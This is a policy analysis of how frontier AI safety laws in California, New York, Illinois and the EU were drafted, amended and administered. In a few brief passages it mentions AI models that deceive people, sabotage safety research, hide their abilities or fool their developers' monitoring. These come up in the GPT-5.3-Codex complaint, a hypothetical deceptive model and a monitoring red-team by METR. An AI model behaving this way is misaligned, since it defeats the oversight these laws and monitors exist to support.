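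A published report that records the reasons for a law's design can partly replace explanations from Wiener and Newsom after they leave office. A new official at the Office of Emergency Services can read why the incident definition is narrow and learn that its designers expected it to grow. Without that record, she might assume the definition reflects a considered judgment about which incidents matter, or a concession to industry that nobody should reopen.

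The panel seems to have given Newsom effective political cover in 2025. He had rejected a bill on the same subject, and the panel gave him grounds for signing a different one. It helped that one of the panel's leaders had opposed the first bill. But this is only evidence about how a law passes. A new governor inherits the statute whether or not its origins were respectable, and whether he defends it will depend more on his own politics than on who advised his predecessor.

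The evidence on copying is mixed. The panel hoped that California would provide a blueprint for others, as Government Technology reported, and Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws of New York and Illinois. A duty adopted in many places depends less on any one of them. But those states copied SB 53 itself, including many of its omissions. Illinois's audit also didn't originate with the panel. The panel's own report mentions that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with yearly third-party audits in 2025, before California had passed anything. The audit proposal survived because several groups wanted it at the same time.

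But a panel has no continuing duties. The first panel finished in June 2025 and had no formal role when lawmakers rewrote SB 53 that September. None of its three leaders was among the four experts of 2026. Of those four, only Hadfield appears in the first panel's report as an author or reviewer, having reviewed the draft. A standing body with a fixed term could have told the legislature in September 2025 that it was adopting half of a recommendation.

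The convening politician also chooses the members. Newsom picked both panels, and he commissioned the second less than four months before the end of his term while preparing, by most accounts, to run for president. Its members had two months, compared with about nine for the first panel. A successor could easily treat its work as part of Newsom's campaign. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, hasn't done so. He has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, though Wiblin noticed that his response left out the cap on AI that designs AI. A new governor can adopt the parts of such a report he likes without having to repeal or even openly reject the rest.

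A harder objection is that some of the people who know enough to advise on frontier AI later work for the companies that build it. Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the November report in that role. Dean Ball, who advised on the 2026 follow-up, has moved to OpenAI. Neither move shows that a company influenced the earlier work, and Anthropic supported SB 53 in any case. But a future legislature will find it harder to treat the 2025 report as disinterested when one of its leaders speaks for a company that the law regulates. Other advisers go into government, such as Michael Chen, who also contributed to the follow-up and now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required by the law. If the law's durability depends on having someone in state government who understands the subject, his appointment may matter more than his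 written contributions.

Industry's influence on SB 53 is easier to trace, and it came mainly after the experts had finished. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than a dozen late changes made in response to opponents, including removing the audit and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had also contributed to the panel's consultation, but the panel kept its call for outside assessment, so choosing more independent experts would not have prevented these changes. Formally requiring the legislature to explain departures from the panel's advice might have made them more awkward.

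The record so far suggests that expert drafting helped California pass a law and preserved ideas the law left out until circumstances favored them again. California's experience does not yet show whether expert drafting helps a law survive a change of leadership, because the same governor convened both panels, signed the law and ordered its revision.

### The European code

The European Union offers a better test of that point, because experts wrote its detailed rules after leading champions had left. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice.

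Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, left in 2024. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for it, resigned that September. The European Commission had appointed independent chairs, most of them academics, to lead the drafting of the code, which began in earnest at the end of that month. The chairs consulted nearly a thousand participants and published the finished code on 10 July 2025. Most of the large American developers signed at least part of it, but Meta refused.

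Besides the chairs' expertise, the Act's deadlines help explain why the work continued. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August, the day the duties began to apply. The chairs missed the first date by about ten weeks and met the second. Companies had reason to cooperate because they would have had less chance to shape the Commission's rules, and officials had a legal deadline to meet whether or not Breton kept pressing for the code. California's panels had nothing comparable, and no default rule takes effect if the legislature ignores the November report.

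The European method has drawbacks. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Large companies also had many months to argue over the wording. The code survived a change of commissioner, but that is little evidence that it would survive a change of political majority, since the broad coalition behind the Act still held most of the seats in Parliament.

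### What a successor must do to undo it

An executive order is the easiest instrument to end, because the next president or governor can revoke it with a signature. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

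The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order, although it was the part most likely to go out of date. SB 1047 used the same threshold, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the 10^26 figure is now in the statutes of three states. A president who revokes a predecessor's order can't also remove a number that state legislatures have enacted.

An agency rule takes more work to undo. Officials normally have to publish a proposal to repeal it, accept comments, give reasons and defend those reasons if someone sues. That can take a year or more, and a new administration has many other rules to deal with. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule in 2024, the reporting duty would probably have remained law until the department withdrew the rule, though officials could have stopped enforcing it immediately.

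To repeal a statute, opponents need a majority in each house and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. In Lewis's study, federal agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end as those without one, which gives a rough idea of how much protection a statute offers. But Congress may have given statutes to the agencies that already had the broadest support, so some of that protection may come from the support rather than the statute.

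The same difficulty affects the most tempting comparison with Biden's order, which is with the federal inventories of AI uses. In December 2020, shortly before leaving office, Trump ordered agencies to list their uses of AI and publish the lists. Congress wrote this requirement into the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022. Agencies kept publishing inventories under Biden, and in April 2025 the budget office of Trump's second administration told them to continue. The inventory requirement has survived two changes of president, while the duty in Biden's order, which was never moved into a statute, ended after one.

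The statute is only part of the reason the inventory survived. Biden kept the inventory going for nearly two years while it still rested on Trump's order, and when Trump returned, the policy was one he had started himself. The inventory also places its burden on government agencies, so no industry has a strong reason to campaign against it, whereas reporting on large training runs affected some of the richest companies in the world. Still, the comparison shows that presidents of both parties kept a modest disclosure duty for years. It also suggests that opposition from regulated companies may be a bigger threat to SB 53 than a change of party.

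A new European Commission could let the code of practice fall out of use, but the duties in the Act would remain until the Parliament and the member states changed them. Details can also change without reopening the whole law. The Act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk by default, but regulators may also consider its capabilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below that threshold, as Bommasani and colleagues described. This approach is much closer to what the California panel wanted than California's own law is.

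Flexibility can also weaken the mandate, because a regulator that can add incident types can usually remove them too, without a vote in the legislature. New York's office can write rules, so a hostile or indifferent superintendent could ask for less detail than the statute's drafters expected, but couldn't excuse developers from duties in the statute itself. In California, officials can neither weaken nor improve the definitions on their own.

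A legislature could partly solve this problem by letting an agency add to the list of reportable incidents by rule, while requiring a new statute to shorten it. Statute would still protect the original duties, and the agency could respond to something like the 2026 attacks without waiting for a bill. Companies would object that reporting burdens could only grow. The legislature could address this objection by making each addition expire after a few years unless the agency renewed it and gave its reasons.

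Timing also affects the choice. Newsom's September order took effect at once and produced a report in two months. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent or the governor called a special session. Supporters of the November proposals could reasonably begin with another order to set up an office or hire evaluators, which a governor can do under existing powers, and leave the statute for later. An order is poorly suited to imposing a duty on companies because, as the federal reporting requirement showed, the statute that is supposed to follow may never pass.

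## Passing the law and amending it

A bill's sponsors need votes and a governor's signature, and they usually give up part of the bill to get them. These concessions affect how long the law lasts, because opponents are likely to seek amendments for whatever they fail to win before passage.

### What SB 53 gave up

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by a vote of 37–0, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made it stricter at a hearing on 16 July 2025. Its amendments added a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers and yearly audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. They also required each developer to disclose whether it could shut down its own models. The committee's main concession was to exempt developers with revenue under $100 million.

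Lawmakers took back much of this by early September. Besides dropping the audits, cutting the maximum penalty and ending the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, they reduced what developers had to make public. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, but under the enacted law they send the state a confidential summary instead. Lawmakers also removed a requirement that a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk explain publicly why. Developers would have had to disclose how long outside testers had access before release and what limits were placed on their freedom to discuss the results; now they must disclose only how far outside evaluators were involved.

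Under the July text, any theft of a model's weights was a reportable incident, as was any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt.

The amendments reduced the requirements for some smaller developers and added requirements for others. Under the July version, a company with $300 million in revenue that had trained a model above the computing threshold would have had to produce the full set of documents and, eventually, undergo an audit. It now has to produce only the short transparency report and incident reports. A company with $50 million in revenue would have had no requirements under the July version, but now has the same ones as the $300 million company. Lawmakers also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but the harm now has to come from a single incident instead of a longer "scheme, or course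 of conduct".

The change in who receives incident reports drew the least attention, but it may matter most after January. Under the July text, developers would have sent these reports to the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately from the governor. The enacted law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor. A governor with little interest in AI can therefore weaken the handling of these reports more than the July text would have allowed, although the Attorney General still decides whether to sue.

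According to the committee's later analysis, more than 50 organizations supported the September bill, including labor unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Nine business groups opposed it, four of them only "unless amended". Anthropic was the only large AI developer on either list. It argued that the bill would legally require what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic also had an interest in making it, since a company that already discloses this information gives up little when its rivals must do the same.

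The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote a joint letter that thanked the drafters for their changes and asked for more. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexibility when a company didn't know all the facts within 15 days, and enforcement only against material failures. They objected to requirements to send risk summaries every three months and to justify redactions. They also wanted the law to cover models based on risk rather than company size, which could have widened it. Their other requests are a fair guide to the amendments that industry will seek once Wiener is gone.

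The September concessions seem aimed more at securing Newsom's signature than at winning votes, since committees had been approving the stricter bill unanimously. The concessions didn't satisfy the trade groups, although the committee noted that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York's three versions

New York legislators removed the RAISE Act's audits before Governor Hochul had any say in the bill. The version Senator Gounardes introduced in March 2025, Senate Bill 6953, required a yearly independent audit from the day the law took effect. It also protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks and capped fines at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations.

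By June the audit and the whistleblower section were gone. Assemblymember Bores explained that his office thought state labor law already protected most of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. For one that has spent $2 billion, the March version allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, ten times the June maximum. Percentage fines would also have risen with training costs, while raising a fixed maximum requires a new bill.

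IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported a near-unanimous Senate vote on 12 June. Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, and Bores negotiated to keep some of New York's provisions. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason in the memo she issued when she signed the bill on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

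Hochul signed the bill in return for a promise that the legislature would pass the agreed changes as a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq (2026). The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which on a literal count was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. Nothing seems to have come of this, but a governor who signs first takes a risk, because New York would have kept the stricter law if the legislature had failed to pass the amendment.

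The table compares the bill that passed in June with the final version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | June 2025 | March 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; also "distilled" copies costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost; no separate rule for distilled copies | Aligned with California; wider for cheaply trained models, narrower for copies |
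| Developers covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Aligned |
| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Aligned; lower casualty number |
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Weakened |
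| Safety plan | Published; state officials can see an almost unredacted copy on request | Published framework, which the developer must follow; no right of access on request | Aligned; mixed |
| Other disclosures | Detailed test records, kept by the developer | Transparency reports, and confidential summaries of internal-use risks | Aligned; more disclosure, but no duty to keep replicable test records |
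| Incidents | Includes stolen weights and failed controls that show increased risk, without actual harm | Mostly limited to actual harm | Weakened to match California |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Strengthened |
| Independent audit | None | None | No change |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened, though repeat fines exceed California's |
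| State office | None; developers report to the Attorney General and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with rulemaking power and funding from developers | Strengthened beyond California |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Delayed |

A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. The law now does not cover a distilled model if its own training uses less computing than the threshold. This exclusion could matter more over time, because distillation is one way to get much of a frontier model's ability with far less computing.

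The ban on unreasonably risky releases was the biggest loss, though it wasn't a disclosure duty. The June text let the Attorney General seek a court order against a violation, so a court might have stopped a release. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit here, since the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk and a company couldn't have known how a court would judge one. The final law is more predictable, but it leaves the release decision to the company.

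The June definition of an incident covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final definition probably misses most of the attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026, some of which the June definition would probably have included.

New York did gain stronger administration. Large developers pay for the new office, so a legislature looking for savings has less reason to cut it. Alignment with California also makes it cheaper to comply with both laws, which gives the industry less reason to fight either one, but it means the two states now share the same mistakes.

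### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois legislators were the first to pass an audit requirement. Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, the legislature passed it by late May 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed it in July. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

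By then Anthropic had changed its position on outside testing. In 2024 it expected some testing to become compulsory but wanted companies and governments to work out the standards through experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules that would require third-party tests and let the authorities block a release. Large developers may find an audit requirement easy to support because they can afford it, but their support makes it harder for a later legislature to argue that audits are unworkable.

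The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Its report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. But auditors have no widely accepted standards for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies have described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". If that is still true at the end of 2027, companies and auditors will both have good grounds to ask for more time.

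California legislators removed audit requirements from at least four AI bills, including SB 53 and two on chatbots, and had enacted no such requirements by July 2026. In September 2026 the state instead enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, meant to create a supply of competent auditors.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzed a version that would have required auditors to publish a description of their procedures, keep their records for ten years and have no financial interest in the companies they audit apart from their fee. It would also have barred them from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, and let anyone report misconduct to the state.

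SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to write the standards that auditors apply and to develop criteria for suspending an auditor's registration. The 2025 version of the bill would instead have given a developer some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified its model. By mid-2026 McNerney had replaced this with voluntary standards at two levels, one for compliance with state law and a higher one for good practice. The Senate vote was 31–7, more divided than its first vote on SB 53.

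The main trade groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025 partly because auditors had no certification, professional rules or common standards. SB 813 was meant to provide them, but the Chamber opposed that bill too unless lawmakers amended it. Its objection to SB 813 is a serious one, even though the Chamber seems to have changed its demands. It argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and cybersecurity to write standards for all of them, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. In response, the committee suggested that McNerney add staff or working groups and tie the standards to that procedure.

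In the June version, the governor chose five of the seven commissioners. After the advocacy group Encode objected, McNerney agreed to let the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee choose one each. The commission had to be set up by 1 July 2027, so unless Newsom fills the seats before he leaves, his successor will choose most of the people who decide what counts as a good AI audit. A successor could use these appointments to weaken the system without asking the legislature for anything.

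### The laws that lawmakers postponed

California amended another AI law, the AI Transparency Act, before it took effect. The act, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires makers of generative AI to put a hidden marker in images, video and audio so that others can tell a machine produced them. It was due to start on 1 January 2026, but AB 853, which he signed in October 2025, moved the start to 2 August 2026. AB 853 also added duties that start later for large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

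Colorado's SB 24-205 covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It requires the developers of these systems and the businesses that use them to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on a revision, and in a special session in August 2025 they delayed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. What they did with the law in 2026 is unconfirmed, so it serves here only as an example of a delay.

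The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties was due to take effect. It moved the two main start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

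| Law | Who must comply | Original wait before the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 3 months | Started on time |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | 3 months | Moved to January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 6 months; 18 for the framework and audits | Not yet in effect |
| California AI Transparency Act | Generative AI services with over a million monthly users | 15 months | Postponed by 7 months |
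| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and business users of AI for important decisions | 20 months | Postponed by 5 months |
| EU high-risk rules | Suppliers and business users of high-risk systems | 24 or 36 months | Postponed by 16 or 12 months |

The number of companies covered only partly explains which laws were postponed. Colorado's law and the European rules reach ordinary employers, banks and hospitals, which gave opponents allies in every legislative district. SB 53 directly affects only a handful of developers. But lawmakers also postponed California's marking law, which covers fairly few companies.

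The amount of new work a law required seems to explain more. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards when SB 53 passed, so they would have gained little from a delay. Colorado and the EU asked many businesses for assessments they had never done, and the European technical standards meant to explain how to do them were late.

The longer the wait between a law's signing and its taking effect, the more time opponents have to change it. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, before the legislature's next regular session had begun. Opponents of Colorado's law had two regular sessions and a special one in which to try to change it. A long wait is often reasonable, since companies and regulators need time to prepare, and lawmakers tend to allow more time when a duty is expensive. It is therefore hard to tell whether a law was amended because of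 the long wait or because of the expense, and six laws are too few to separate the two causes.

The final version of the RAISE Act lengthened the wait before it takes effect by more than nine months, even though the law affects few companies. Of the duties in the three state laws, the Illinois audit appears most at risk of postponement. It is new and expensive, it depends on standards that don't yet exist, and legislators have until the end of 2027 to change their minds. In its favor, it covers very few companies, and two of the largest support it.

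### SB 53's review clause

SB 53 tries to avoid becoming outdated through a review clause, under which the California Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on the definitions that decide who must comply. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider the standards used elsewhere. It can propose a different test, such as one based on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it.

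The obvious criticism is that the department can't change the law itself. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not to include companies that were poorly funded or well behind the leading developers. If he found that such companies posed a serious danger, he would have had to report to the legislature and wait, as the department does now.

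The clause covers only who must comply, which is a less noticed weakness. The department has no instruction to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the contents of the framework or the size of the fines. The incident definition was the part that failed in 2026, and Newsom's successor has no duty to order another study of it.

New York's clause is better designed. From 2028, the state's office must report every year on incidents and on developments relevant to the law, and may recommend changes to any part of it. The report goes to the governor and to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, so the majority can't easily hide a recommendation it dislikes.

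One good reason to leave definitions to elected legislators is that a company would find it easier to lobby one official than two chambers. A sensible compromise would be to require the legislature to vote on the department's recommendation within a set time. Legislators could still reject it, but they would have to do so on the record.

### Questions to ask of an amendment

The best way to judge an amendment is to compare how the law treats a particular company before and after it. Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March 2027 with a transparency report that leaves out the risk summaries. Under the present law, it has violated SB 53 that day and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. With the trade groups' 60-day correction period, even if the state noticed the omission immediately, the developer could publish the summaries on 30 April, after people had been using the model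 for two months, and pay nothing. The written duties would look the same, but a developer could treat the deadline for its report as optional.

It also matters who receives the information and whom they answer to. Some of the biggest amendments to SB 53 kept a disclosure but changed who receives it. Internal risk assessments went to a state office instead of the public, and incident reports went to an office under the governor instead of an elected Attorney General. An amendment like this can look like a technical correction because it doesn't remove any duties.

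When an amendment delays a compliance date, its effect depends partly on whether companies have started to comply. Companies that have already built a reporting system lose little by keeping it, while those that haven't will welcome the delay and may ask for another. The effect also depends on what must happen before the new date. A delay until the state publishes auditing standards has a clear purpose, provided the bill specifies what happens if the state never publishes them. A one-year delay with no work planned for that year gives opponents another session to seek repeal.

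Any new fine or threshold deserves a separate check of whether it will still make sense in five years without another bill. New York legislators replaced a percentage with a fixed sum in 2025, and the difference between the two grows whenever training costs rise.

Amendments are hardest to judge when they strengthen a law in some ways and weaken it in others. Hochul's amendments gave New York a funded office with rulemaking power, but they removed the release ban and most of the incident definition and cut the maximum fine by 90%. Whether New York gained more than it lost depends on how the office uses its powers, which nobody can know before it opens. California could face a similar choice in 2027 if a bill to widen incident reporting also contains a correction period. Supporters should ask whether they could pass the wider reporting without the correction period, because a company that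 has 60 days to correct a late incident report has little reason to send it within 48 hours.

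## Turning the duties into routine

Once legislators have finished amending a transparency law, its effects depend mostly on the company employees who send the filings and the state employees who read them. The duty has become routine when both do this on schedule because it's their job, whether or not a governor or senator is watching. This kind of routine would help SB 53 under an indifferent governor, the law's most likely problem after January, because the work would continue without the governor's attention.

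### How a duty becomes a habit

In state government, the process starts with assigning the reports to a named office, because otherwise no one is responsible for reading them. The office then needs staff who understand the filings and funding to keep them beyond the current year. A form or portal turns the statute's general language into specific items for companies to fill in. Fixed deadlines let officials see when a filing is missing, and so can everyone else if the record is public. The first penalty usually comes after all of this is in place. Until then, company lawyers have to guess, in part, how the state interprets the law.

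Companies also turn their legal duties into routine. A National Law Review (2026) guide to New York's RAISE Act advises developers to give every commitment in their framework an owner, keep a calendar of filings, and arrange backups for the people who handle incident reports. It also suggests rehearsing with a simulated incident.

A rehearsal would help the imaginary company whose engineers find a deceptive model in May 2027. New York's 72-hour reporting period may start well before anyone is certain an incident has occurred. If the engineers don't know whom to tell, they could spend two of the three days finding out. A compliance officer who already has a draft form and a lawyer on call might finish the report in an afternoon. That officer would probably keep reporting for some time after state officials lost interest, because someone would have to put their name to the decision to stop.

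However, staff can get into the habit of making bad filings as easily as good ones. For example, they may routinely copy last quarter's summary, change the date and send it on time.

### The offices in California and New York

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs its reporting channel through its cybersecurity center. The center's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use the portal to send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The team's size, its budget and the number of reports it has received are unconfirmed. The office's first yearly report, due by 1 January 2027, should give some idea of how many reports have come in.

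The anonymized report may not give much else. Johnson (2025), a CalMatters reporter, pointed out that it won't reveal which models were involved. The statute, in the copy on CounselStack, also forbids the office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. A cautious official could use those exceptions to justify a very short report.

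Cal OES receives little information about each incident. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), from the legal think tank LawAI, an incident report has to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't authorize Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but not to another developer whose models might fail in the same way. Even an energetic official could do little with a report except file it, and people rarely keep doing careful work when nothing comes of it.

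New York has built more of its system before its law takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, is in charge. Hochul presented it on 21 September 2026 with its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, according to Infobae (2026). Gilman is the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act and used to be a lawyer and compliance executive at Theta Lake, a technology company. His experience is in corporate compliance rather than model failures, so the office will also need technical staff.

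DIGIT's registration portal is already open, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state's guidance gives them 30 days after each calendar quarter ends to send their summaries of internal-use risk, unless the office agrees to another schedule. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. On 1 May, an official could compare the list of registered companies with the filings and see which companies had not filed. An official in California would first have to look up the schedule each company had set for itself.

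New York has also opened a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers (2026). The center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Its staff will work for a university, so a new governor is less likely to replace them or redirect their work. But this funding isn't a yearly appropriation, and the center's usefulness will also depend on whether its researchers can see the confidential summaries or only public documents.

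In both states the main penalties depend on the Attorney General. According to the National Law Review, New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Its size and budget are unconfirmed, and a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes California Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", but whether he has hired them is unconfirmed.

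Bonta's lawyers already have plenty of other AI work. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions an investigation of sexual images made with xAI's model Grok, a letter to 12 companies about chatbots and children, and two new child-safety laws that the office expects to enforce. Enforcing SB 53 competes with this work for their time, and a case about children is much easier to explain to voters than one about a missing risk summary.

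### The first year of published frameworks

California keeps no register of the companies that must publish a framework. To check whether they have all complied, someone has to decide which companies the law covers and visit each one's website. No complete list for 2026 has been confirmed. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and G42, had published frameworks before the law took effect, although some may be too small for the law's heavier duties.

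Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and backed each score with quotations from the company's text. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

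| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The low scores on governance are the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without any scientific advance. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Low scores on analysis are easier to understand, since nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of a new model. Even so, no company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

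These scores don't show that anyone broke SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The criteria are also demanding, and an industry only a few years old was bound to score poorly compared with aviation. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was lead author of the work the criteria came from. The grading dates from December 2025, just before the law took effect, so it is most useful as a baseline. Applying the same criteria in 2027 could show whether legal force had made the companies' promises more exact or more cautious.

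Companies may make vaguer promises once breaking one can bring a fine, because their lawyers will prefer vague wording. Stelling and colleagues already found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions like pausing development. They also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

SB 53 should make that harder, because a developer that materially changes its framework now has to publish its reasons. But in 2026, according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, warned that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments. If the warning is right, either those commitments were outside the companies' frameworks or some companies failed to publish the reasons the law requires.

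Outsiders can learn least about the models that a company uses only internally. Some of these help build their successors, so an undetected fault in one could spread to later models. SB 53 doesn't specify what developers' confidential risk summaries for such models must contain, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026). A developer has to summarize only the assessments it chose to make, LawAI adds, so a company that looks less closely at its own models has less to report.

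Charnock and colleagues suggest that a useful summary for the state would include how long the models work without a person steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also cover who inside the company can use the models and whether the company has tested if they can fool its monitoring. Their paper is a proposal, and they didn't examine the confidential summaries, which may already contain some of this information.

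Developers could object that these details would reveal their research plans to competitors and their safeguards to attackers. Under the paper's proposal, developers would publish only a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. There is some precedent for this, since a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. But METR specializes in this work, and a state office would need officials who could understand the details and keep them secure.

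### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read that framework as requiring special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

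OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

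The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has been confirmed. OpenAI's reading may well have been correct, but a public decision either way would have shown companies who gets the benefit of the doubt when a framework is unclear. If developers get it, they gain by writing unclear frameworks. If they can also explain what a framework means in a document released with the model, they may never have to publish a revised framework and justify the change.

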